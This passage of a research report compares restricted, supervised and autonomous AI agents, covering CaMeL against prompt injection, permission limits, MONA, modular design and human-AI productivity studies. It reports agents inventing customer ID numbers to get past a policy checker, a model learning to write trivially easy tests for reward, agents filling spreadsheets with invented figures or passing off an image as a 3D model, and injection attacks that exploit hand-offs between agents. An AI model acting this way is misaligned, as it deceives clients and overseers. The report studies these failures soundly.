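Peters-Gill and colleagues measured both. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a supplier's email might tell the invoice agent to pay a different account. CaMeL, a defense that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. The other reads the emails and documents but cannot use any tools. Text in an email can change a value in the plan or determine which of its prewritten branches runs, but it cannot add a step.

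A CaMeL agent acts without approval, so it is a bounded system rather than a tool. Its test scores show how much performance is lost by committing to a plan early, not how much a system would lose by waiting for a person.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models with and without CaMeL, in teams where one agent hands work to several specialists. Besides the industrial tasks, they used 97 tasks in office work, banking and travel, then repeated those tasks with attacks planted in the data. The figures are percentages, first without CaMeL and then with it.

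| Model | Industrial tasks completed | Office, banking and travel tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 → 67.0 | 69.1 → 53.6 | 1.5 → 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 → 82.1 | 86.6 → 73.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 → 64.3 | 78.4 → 38.1 | 36.1 → 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 → 55.4 | 76.3 → 42.3 | 24.6 → 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 → 20.5 | 27.8 → 13.4 | 2.1 → 0.0 |

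The average loss on the industrial tasks was 21.6 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues see a trend toward smaller losses in more capable models, but they acknowledge that it is uneven. Claude Fable 5, for example, had the highest unrestricted score on the industrial tasks but still lost more there than GPT-4.1 did. Its low scores on the other set have a different cause, since it refused more than half of those tasks even without an attack. On the ones it accepted, its score fell from 91.1 to 84.4 percent. The margins of error are six to nine points on most of the industrial scores, so GPT-5.5's five-point loss there could be nothing, or more than ten points.

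Most of the failures came from tasks where the need for another step appeared only after the agent had looked at the data. An unrestricted invoice agent that finds a bill for 40 crates and a receipt for 36 can write to the warehouse, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already provided for a mismatch.

Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL cut completed tasks by 40 points and successful attacks by 36 points, but the second reduction helps only when someone attempts an attack. If one task in a hundred carried an attack (an invented rate), CaMeL would be worth using only if a successful attack did at least about 113 times as much harm as a completed task did good. That much harm is easy to imagine from an agent that can move money, but probably not from one that books meeting rooms.

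CaMeL had no measured benefit with GPT-5.5, because no attack succeeded even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on this result, since attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model in a large test. CaMeL's main attraction is a guarantee that planted text cannot add actions, and testing against a fixed set of known attacks can't measure the value of that guarantee. The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. The few attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL worked because one agent passed text from a web page to another, which treated it as an instruction. A stricter version of CaMeL stopped those attacks too, but lowered performance on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

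Planning in advance has greater drawbacks when the surroundings are harder to predict. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen, so it has to write branches for cookie banners, failed clicks and pages that may already be open. An average plan had about 40 branches, compared with 4 for tasks in which the agent calls named functions such as "send email". Frontier models kept at most 57 percent of their normal performance, although some small open models improved by up to 19 percent. A task counted as solved if any of several attempts worked, so a user who gets one attempt should expect a lower success rate.

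### Taking permissions away

Davidovich and colleagues restricted what the agent could access but not how it planned. They tested 12 pairings of model and scaffold under the kinds of controls that large firms use. Under the strictest policy, the agent ran as an ordinary user, could write to only a few folders, and could reach only approved internet addresses.

Every pairing completed fewer tasks and cost more to run, with success falling by 7 to 18 points and cost rising by 16 to 167 percent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest rise in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost but lost 18 points. Measuring only success would have made Grok 4.5 look the best suited to a locked-down office, while measuring only cost would have favored Luna.

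Part of the loss came from the test. Seven of the 89 tasks required something the policy forbade, so no agent could pass them. Some of the automatic graders were also too strict. In one task, agents built the right program in a folder where they were allowed to write, but the grader checked only the usual folder and failed all 36 attempts. With a corrected grader, 81 percent passed. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent.

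Most of the remaining loss came from 32 tasks whose reference solutions no longer worked under the policy. Davidovich and colleagues identified these by replaying every task's reference solution before analysing the agents' results. Agents lost 16 points on those tasks and only about 2 on the other 50. A firm could run the same check on its own routine jobs, then either loosen the policy for the ones that fail or give them to people. Agents also learned of each restriction only by running into it, so telling them the rules beforehand might reduce the loss.

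The study provides only the left-hand side of the break-even rule because it doesn't measure whether the policy prevented any harm.

### Scores that count harm as success

A completion rate can be misleading if it includes tasks the agent completed by breaking the rules. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) therefore counted safe and unsafe successes separately in *The Verifier Tax*. They used simulated airline and shop customers, and kept the model, the tools and nearly all the instructions the same across versions. In the restricted version, a checker compared each proposed action with company policy and sent violations back for another try.

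The checker intervened in up to 94 percent of conversations, and the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge for AI). Yet in most settings fewer than 5 percent of tasks succeeded without a violation. Often the model had made up a customer's identification number to get past the identity check. The checker was never a firm limit, because the software let the last proposal through after three rejections. Both models were also small. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has independently replicated it. Still, the separation of safe from unsafe successes is worth copying, because an unrestricted agent that skips identity checks will look more productive than a restricted one unless evaluators subtract those cases.

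MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, shows how the same problem can affect training. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the reward that follows it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead used only the action's immediate reward, which could include an overseer's opinion of how useful the action looked for later steps. They gave both methods identical feedback.

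In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its measured reward rose while its code got worse on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. A developer who compared the two models by measured reward would therefore conclude that MONA hurt performance, even though it improved the code, which was the result the developer wanted.

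This evidence is encouraging but narrow. Each episode had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They expect MONA to perform somewhat worse in general, because a system that learns only what its overseer can appreciate is unlikely to find anything like AlphaGo's move 37, which baffled experts before it proved brilliant. They don't recommend the method for current systems.

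Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, report a similar gain from a safer design. They trained a small model to finish tasks without using more authority than each one needed. Safe success rose from 64 to 98 percent, and cases of excess authority fell from 4.6 to 0.8 percent. However, the baseline was the same model before it practised on 1,500 tasks, so some of the improvement may come from practice alone.

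### Paying only for the dangerous actions

If most actions are harmless, a developer can save money by restricting only the others. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, argues that the usual objection to expensive safety measures assumes they add costs to every action. If a fraction f of actions costs k times as much as usual and the rest cost the same as before, the total rises by f × (k − 1) of its original value. With 1 percent of actions at 20 times the usual cost, the increase is 19 percent. Applying the same measure to every action would raise costs by 1,900 percent. Gooen's own example is a hundredfold cost on one action in a thousand, which adds about 10 percent.

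The fraction has to be a share of spending rather than of actions, though, and dangerous actions may cost more than average. If that 1 percent of actions already accounted for 10 percent of spending, the increase would be 190 percent.

Recognising dangerous actions beforehand is the harder problem. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It sends 585 actions for the expensive treatment, so costs rise by 111 percent instead of 19, and ten dangerous actions still go through unprotected. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent reduces the cost increase to 36 percent, but the detector still misses those ten actions.

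Gooen expects some cases to be obvious, such as work on important databases or frontier AI models, but gives no figures for how well anyone can identify the rest. A commenter on *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked whether the top few percent of tasks would be ranked by risk or capability. Gooen concedes that risk might be spread widely rather than concentrated, but doubts it.

Harmful actions will probably often be hard to recognize. Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click can log a user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. Harm can also build up over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues define a class of failures that require at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Their easy programming tests fit this class, since each test was correct. A detector that checks one action at a time would miss these cases.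 *Toward Safe LLM Agents* concludes that safety rules should apply to whole plans.

Adjusting the limits to each task seems to help. *SkillScope* (2026) describes a system for the packaged instructions that agents load for particular jobs, which adds restrictions based on the user's request. It reports that this cut the number of task sequences with excessive permissions from 249 to 27, and that the agents could still complete all 249 tasks. Removing the risky actions instead substantially damaged legitimate work. The remaining 27 are still about one in nine, which is a high rate if any of them could be catastrophic.

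Gooen's other proposal needs less detection. A firm can arrange its work so that dangerous actions have to pass through one narrow point, as companies do when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send a request. The wholesaler's software could read, compare and draft freely if money could leave only through a single payment function with an expensive check on it. Nobody would have to guess which of its actions were payments, but the check would still have to catch wrong ones. The arrangement is much less useful against harm that doesn't pass through a single point, such as small faults that a programming agent spreads through thousands of ordinary edits.

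## Can systems built from separate parts keep up with end-to-end training?

Several of the safer designs in the previous section divide an AI system into parts. CaMeL separates planning from reading, and the wholesaler's payment function separates deciding from paying. Tests of such designs show how much performance particular models lose when the system is divided. Some people expect this loss to keep growing as computers improve, because in several fields AI researchers got better results once they stopped telling the machine how to do the work.

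### The bitter lesson

This expectation usually starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which Sutton (2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Over the few years of a typical project, researchers treat computing power as fixed, so the obvious way to improve a system is to add what they know about the problem. This works at first, but far more computing power later becomes available, and the hand-built system is often badly suited to using it.

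Speech recognition is one of Sutton's examples. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in which many entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate how likely one sound is to follow another and how likely each is to produce a given signal. These models relied less on linguistics and more on calculation, and they won. Over the following decades statistical methods came to dominate language processing as a whole. Deep learning then used even less built-in knowledge, along with huge training sets. Sutton describes similar histories in chess, Go and computer vision.

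To reach a conclusion about AI safety, one has to add the premise that people's opinions about how to divide a task count as built-in knowledge. Suppose people use such opinions to divide the invoice software into services they can inspect, one to read documents, one to diagnose the problem and one to draft the payment. If this premise holds, a rival that learns the whole job from results will find a better division, or manage without one, and its lead will grow with computing power.

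Sutton doesn't argue for that premise. He objects to researchers building their own discoveries into a system, but never discusses whether it should have separate parts. Two of his examples count against the stronger reading. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won through massive search, and Sutton says learning played little role, so it wasn't an example of successful end-to-end training. Modern vision networks also keep some human design, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image.

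### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defends systems made of separate parts. He describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which general intelligence comes from a growing collection of task-focused systems. Some of these systems develop new services, so the collection can keep expanding without any single agent having all the abilities.

Drexler claims that this arrangement sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality. Buyers want specific tasks done, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. An agent that rewrites itself would add risk without adding anything buyers want. Drexler also answers the objection that many separate systems would cost too much to develop. He replies that it rests on the idea of cutting up a finished all-purpose mind, whereas engineers assemble products from components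 they already have.

Drexler also thinks that separate parts can perform better. A driving system trained only on roads would seldom encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds. A separate model of human behaviour, trained on many settings, could supply that missing knowledge. Drexler doesn't object to training individual components end-to-end, but he doubts that it is a good way to produce one system that both drives and holds a witty conversation.

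Part of Drexler's case is true by definition. He says that "comprehensive" in his model means as much as "general" in AGI, and he includes a service that coordinates all the others behind a seamless interface. A collection defined this way can do anything an agent can, but the definition leaves open how much the coordination costs and how long it takes. The only agents he thinks nobody needs are self-modifying systems with broad goals of their own, and he counts stable agents with bounded tasks as services. An agent that pays invoices up to €500 would fit his scheme, so his argument is little help to someone who wants to sell a tool instead.

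Language models have since weakened Drexler's suggestion that generality is easier to assemble than to train. One pre-trained model can now translate, draft letters and write programs, and developers adapt it to particular jobs afterwards. The main remaining difficulty for his claim is coordination. If each service has only part of the information, it has to summarise that part for the others, which have to wait for the summary. In trading or cyberwarfare, a rival with all the information in one place could respond sooner and more consistently. Drexler doesn't expect market forces alone to prevent AGI agents, and he thinks people will probably build them unless somebody actively stops it.

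### Fixed steps in software repair

Software repair offers the most direct comparison between systems that follow fixed steps and agents that choose their own. The benchmark SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real problems from Python projects, and a system has to write a patch for each. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a program in which the researchers set the order of the steps, so the language model never chooses what to do next. The model first picks suspicious files, then functions within them, then places to edit. It then writes 40 candidate patches and a test meant to reproduce the fault. Ordinary software runs the tests, keeps the patches that do best and submits the most common one.

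With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32 percent of the problems at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent, an early free agent, solved 18 percent at $2.51 with GPT-4. Because the models differ, other GPT-4o systems make a fairer comparison. Moatless, an open-source agent, solved 24.7 percent at $0.14, and MentatBot, a closed commercial one, solved 38 percent. Agentless's fixed workflow beat the open-source agents of its day but not the best commercial ones, and it wasn't the cheapest. Xia and colleagues used published scores for the other systems instead of rerunning them.

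They attributed their success to the weaknesses of models at the time. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, get confused, and let an early mistake spoil everything after it. This reason for fixing the steps in advance weakens as models improve.

Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps, and *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that it can't go back and revise its diagnosis when every patch fails. The tests Agentless wrote were also often wrong. Of the 213 that reproduced a fault, only 94 passed when Xia and colleagues applied the correct fix. An agent that chooses its own steps might suspect the test and rewrite it, but Agentless has only a built-in fallback, which is to ignore the test if no patch passes.

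According to *PatchPilot*, most repair systems left the planning to the model by early 2025, but some systems kept a fixed workflow. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) keeps the three stages of Agentless but simplifies the search for the fault, so that the model can spend more of its reasoning on the repair. It also applies reinforcement learning only to the repair step. The design removes detailed human instructions, in line with Sutton's view, but still uses focused training inside a structure that people designed, which is closer to Drexler's. Finding out which approach is ahead now would require running the same current model with a fixed workflow and with its own planning, on the same budget.

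### Dividing the work among agents

Developers can also divide a job among several agents, each with its own view of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents in a team either worked in isolation, debated as equals, took direction from a coordinator, or had both a coordinator and discussion. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and maximum number of steps.

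The table gives the single agent's average success rate, followed by the relative change with the best and worst kind of team.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

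The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3 percent, but this hides large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A team divided this work among agents for looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting agent was necessary, and used the rest of its budget on messages.

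In the invoice job, separate agents could fetch the order, the delivery record and the payment history at the same time. But working out why the payment stalled depends on comparing all three, and an agent given only a summary of the delivery record might miss that the warehouse signed for 36 crates.

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, though the office tasks are an exception. Their full statistical model picked the best arrangement in 87 percent of held-out cases but explained only about 37 percent of the variation in them. The software repair and command-line tests used 20 tasks each, so the 2 percent changes there amount to just one or two attempts out of 160. The AI models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and better ones may coordinate better or need less help.

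These teams are made up of copies of general models that weren't trained separately for their roles, so the study isn't a full test of Drexler's services. It does measure the coordination problem, which his definition doesn't settle. Coordination can cause severe losses when each step depends on the last, but dividing the work can also bring large gains.

### What GPT-6 Astra could carry forward

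The software around a model, called its harness, can matter as much as the division of labour. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

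In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but this doesn't explain the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 98.6 percent in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result.

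OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent once it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible. It trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, so a harness that discards that reasoning makes the model work out the game again at every move.

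The better harness, which is ordinary software, added 37 points by removing a restriction on what Astra can remember. It doesn't divide the games into steps or include instructions for playing them, and Astra chooses every move in both harnesses. The gain is therefore not good evidence for the value of structure outside the model.

The adapter is awkward for safety because it preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. ARC Prize can read the notes that Astra writes in the Standard harness, although they are in a dense shorthand. Limiting the model's memory to notes that people could inspect therefore lowered its score by 36 points at the maximum setting. A model that had learned to work from readable notes might lose much less, but neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI tested one.

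### Plans, information and permissions

Sutton's argument counts most against steps that people fix in advance, because a fixed sequence encodes human knowledge of how to do the job. The successors to Agentless fit this pattern, since they either handed the planning to the model or simplified the instructions. Parts don't necessarily disappear when people stop designing them. In another test by ARC Prize, Astra could run its own code, and for a maze game with guards it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, plus one that checked its predictions. People can read such programs, but they no longer decide in advance what the parts will be.

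Boundaries on information barely reduce performance, or even improve it, when they follow a natural division of the work, as in the financial analysis, but they do serious harm when they interrupt one continuous piece of reasoning, as in the ARC games. Sutton's argument counts more against limits on what a system may learn from, such as MONA's, because he expects the gains to come from learning.

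A limit on an agent's permissions doesn't specify how to do the task. The €500 ceiling doesn't determine where the invoice agent looks for four missing crates, and more computing power won't lead to a better way of investigating that the ceiling rules out. But like the clerk's checks, the ceiling becomes harder to justify as the software gets more reliable.

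## Supervised and autonomous AI compared on real work

The experiments with CaMeL and office permissions measured what agents lose when developers restrict them, but not how an agent compares with a person who uses AI as a tool. Since late 2025, several groups have given agents and people the same kinds of professional work, and a few have also studied people doing that work with AI.

### Forty-eight freelancers and four agents

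For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 computer tasks such as checking attendance records, predicting share prices and designing a logo. The freelancers could use any software they liked, including AI. Four agents did the same tasks alone: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Programs then checked all the work at several points in each task.

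The agents were much faster and cheaper than the freelancers. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 percent less time. Freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower, and some failures were hard to spot. One agent, which couldn't read scanned bills, filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented figures and didn't mention it. Another had trouble extracting numbers from the company reports it was supposed to use, so it searched for other copies online.

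Failures like these reduce the saving. Suppose a firm tries the $2.39 agent first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If the agent succeeds half the time (an invented rate) and its failures are obvious, the average cost is $14.79 per task, a saving of $10. If somebody has to check every result, the firm saves nothing once each check costs $10, about two-fifths of the freelancer's price. Checking a spreadsheet against scanned bills could easily cost that much, because the checker has to read the bills.

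About a quarter of the freelancers used AI themselves. Most used it for augmentation, working through the task with the system, for instance by asking ChatGPT for design ideas. This group finished 24.3 percent faster than people who worked without AI. The rest used it for automation, handing over the whole task, and were 17.7 percent slower. They spent much of their time checking and debugging the AI's output. Automation also changed how they did the work, with only 40.3 percent of their steps matching those of people working without AI, compared with 76.8 percent for augmentation.

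This is the result most favourable to tools, but it comes from very few people. Only 12 of the 48 workers used AI, about nine for augmentation and three for automation. They also chose how to use it, and Wang and colleagues point out that people with less expertise were more likely to hand over the whole task, so the three who used automation might have been slow without AI too.

The study also includes a small test of teamwork. Manus had failed at data analysis because it couldn't find the right files. When a person gathered the files first, Manus produced a correct spreadsheet 68.7 percent faster than a person working alone. The person did only the step that the agent couldn't, instead of approving every action. This division of work is promising, although the researchers picked a case where they already knew what had gone wrong. Some of these gaps may also be easy to close without a person's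 help. An agent that had failed to extract data from bills succeeded once the researchers gave it a description of how a human had done the job.

### Assigning AI at random

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and chance decided whether they could use AI on each one. Random assignment keeps systematic differences between people who choose AI and those who don't from skewing the results. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

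That result is now out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). METR estimated that returning developers worked about 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 percent faster, though both margins of error included no effect. These estimates are probably too low, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

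Both experiments compared people working with and without AI. Neither included an agent working alone, so the results show how much a tool helps an expert but not whether the expert still adds anything.

### When a person helps and when a person hurts

*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone with human experts who could use agents if they wanted. The benchmark simulated offices for five jobs, including logistics manager and researcher. Each office held about 4,000 files on average, including old drafts, and some folders were badly named. On a 100-task version of the benchmark, twenty experts met 80.7 percent of the grading criteria. The best agent working alone, the model GLM-5.1 in a scaffold called DeepAgent, met nearly 60 percent, and the average across 15 pairings of model and scaffold was 45.1 percent.

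The experts' advantage grew as the work got harder. The agents' average fell from 51.4 percent on easy tasks to 35.7 percent on hard ones, while the experts' scores hardly declined. Agents were better at finding the relevant files than at working out how those files related to each other, such as which of several versions was current. They also did better in the developer's and researcher's offices than in those of the product and operations managers, where requests were vaguer.

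The comparison doesn't show how much of the 80.7 percent was due to AI, because the main results include no experts working without it. The scaffold also had a large effect. On one task, preparing a strategy presentation, GLM-5.1 met 21 of 25 criteria in the OpenClaw scaffold and none in DeepAgent. Several of the models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, now have stronger successors, so the 20-point gap is probably out of date.

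In Workspace-Bench, people did the work better than the agents. When the AI is better, though, adding a person can make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something.

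The wholesaler's clerk could have the same effect. Suppose the software is right about 95 bills in 100. If she corrects two of its five mistakes but changes four payments that were already right, the number of correct payments drops to 93. She improves the result only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Gwern described the same effect in chess.

The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly predate agents, and many involved a single judgment, such as a diagnosis, rather than hours of work. They are good evidence that a person's approval doesn't automatically improve accuracy, but weaker evidence about how much a person helps by gathering files or explaining what a client wants.

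### Freelance work from brief to delivery

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents without a human supervisor on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly on the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include work in architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work and the work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's did.

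The best score has risen quickly.

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early reports, such as Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), gave 16.1 percent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The early figure matches 35 successes out of 218 and the July figure matches 38 out of 240, so the evaluators probably finished the remaining projects afterwards.

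The November figure comes from a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). It reports the Center's claim that the score doubles every three months, which fits a sixteenfold increase in just over a year. That pace can't last, since two more doublings would take the score past 100 percent. It also depends heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. The runner-up in November, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 21.3 percent of the projects, and GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8 percent. Without Fable 5.2, the record would have risen by only 5.5 points since July.

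Better testing conditions account for some of the increase. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI system that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The scores don't show how much each change contributed.

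The larger budgets also make agents look more expensive than they did in Wang and colleagues' study. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, three times the limit for the other two models it tested in July. At the full $150 per attempt, each successful project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 per project for professionals. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each success would cost about $360. Actual spending was probably lower, because the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish within it.

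Agents do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports, and finding and organising data, Welingelichte Kringen reports. They do worst when many files have to be consistent with each other, as with a building plan or a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. They also often fail at programming. The trouble with related files is similar to what Tang and colleagues found in office work. Project length seems to matter less, since in July the models' success rates were no lower on projects that had taken the professionals longer.

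Agents still faked work in 2026. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety found that an AI judge tends to miss such fakes, because catching them requires opening the 3D model in the right program and inspecting it. The judge rated 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects as successful, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent. Workspace-Bench also relied on an AI judge, so its scores for agents may be too high as well, though its tasks involved fewer visual files.

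### What the benchmarks leave out

Brand and Burnham object that these tests are too tidy. The agent receives one complete set of instructions and delivers one result. It can't ask the client a question or show a draft, and it doesn't need to know the company's policies. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required contact with people to keep the test standard, so the Index omits much of the work in which a person would be most useful to an agent.

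The apparent size of the gap also depends on the tasks chosen. In February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 percent. The top score on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, was 30 percent. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of mostly research and writing tasks from 44 occupations, the best model matched or beat the professional's work in 74 percent of comparisons. Brand and Burnham expect models that score highly to shift professionals toward delegating and checking work, as has already happened in programming, rather than to replace whole jobs.

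Agents' Last Exam is useful here because it measures partial as well as full success. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a version with 122 professional tasks, such as laying out a circuit board or finding out why a payment system has failed, which fixed programs grade against hidden answers. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9 percent of tasks fully completed. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 43.4 percent, and GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6 percent, only four tasks fewer than the leader. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 30.3 percent in the same scaffold, about 12 points less than Astra.

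With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4 percent. If each completed task earned full marks, the ones it failed earned about 58 percent on average. Unfinished work like this could be very useful to a person who can complete it, depending on how easily they can find the fault. A circuit board with one missing connection may take minutes to repair, but a financial table with a few invented numbers may have to be redone from the beginning. Agents' Last Exam doesn't measure how long these repairs take.

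None of these studies varies supervision alone. Wang and colleagues' freelancers decided whether to use AI and which parts of the task to give it. Tang and colleagues' experts contributed their own knowledge as well as supervision, and could use whichever help they wanted. On the Remote Labor Index, each newer generation of models was tested with better software and more time, and no group of freelancers used the same models. An AI-assisted professional in late 2026 might therefore be much faster than the professional whose work set the Index's standard, or might mostly slow the agent down.

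Researchers could use the Index's projects to compare supervised and autonomous AI. They could assign each project at random to Fable 5.2 alone, a freelancer alone, or a freelancer with Fable 5.2, and record the total cost of every project that a client would accept. They could also limit some of the assisted freelancers to an hour, to see whether brief supervision achieves most of the benefit of longer supervision. Fable 5.2 alone might already be cheapest for logos and sound effects, but an hour of a professional's time might still be worth far more than it costs on house plans, where the files have to match each other.

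## How much autonomy users grant, and the limits of human attention

Outside experiments, people choose how closely to supervise an AI system. Most of the published data on their choices comes from Anthropic, which sells both a chat assistant and agents. Independent researchers have focused more on the people who check the output, mainly in software companies and open-source projects.

### Augmentation and automation in the Economic Index

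Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. Claude classifies samples of conversations by how the person worked with it. Anthropic counts a conversation as augmentation if the user learns something, develops a piece of work with Claude or gets feedback. A conversation counts as automation if the user just gives an instruction, such as "translate this document", or hands over a task and then sends corrections, such as asking for a more casual email.

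These categories leave out what the user does afterwards. If the wholesaler's clerk asks Claude to draft a reply to a supplier, then checks the draft against the delivery record and sends it herself, the conversation counts as automation even though she is using Claude as a tool.

In the chat product, the lead has switched between augmentation and automation twice. Anthropic's first report classed 57 percent of conversations as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. By September 2025, automation was slightly ahead, at 49 percent to 47. Augmentation recovered to 52 percent in the November 2025 sample, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*.

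Businesses can also build Claude into their own software through its programming interface, or API. Automation made up 77 percent of this use in the September 2025 report and remained dominant in January 2026. Anthropic's explanation is that programs send the requests. If the wholesaler's software sent 500 bills through the API overnight and the clerk reviewed the results in the morning, Anthropic would see only the automated requests.

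The two series also affect each other. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes programming tasks moving from collaborative use in chat to more automated use through the API. This shift changes the mix of conversations left in chat, so the chat figures can change even if the remaining users keep their habits. The June 2026 report's figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones because Anthropic replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling and grouped chat with Cowork, an agent product.

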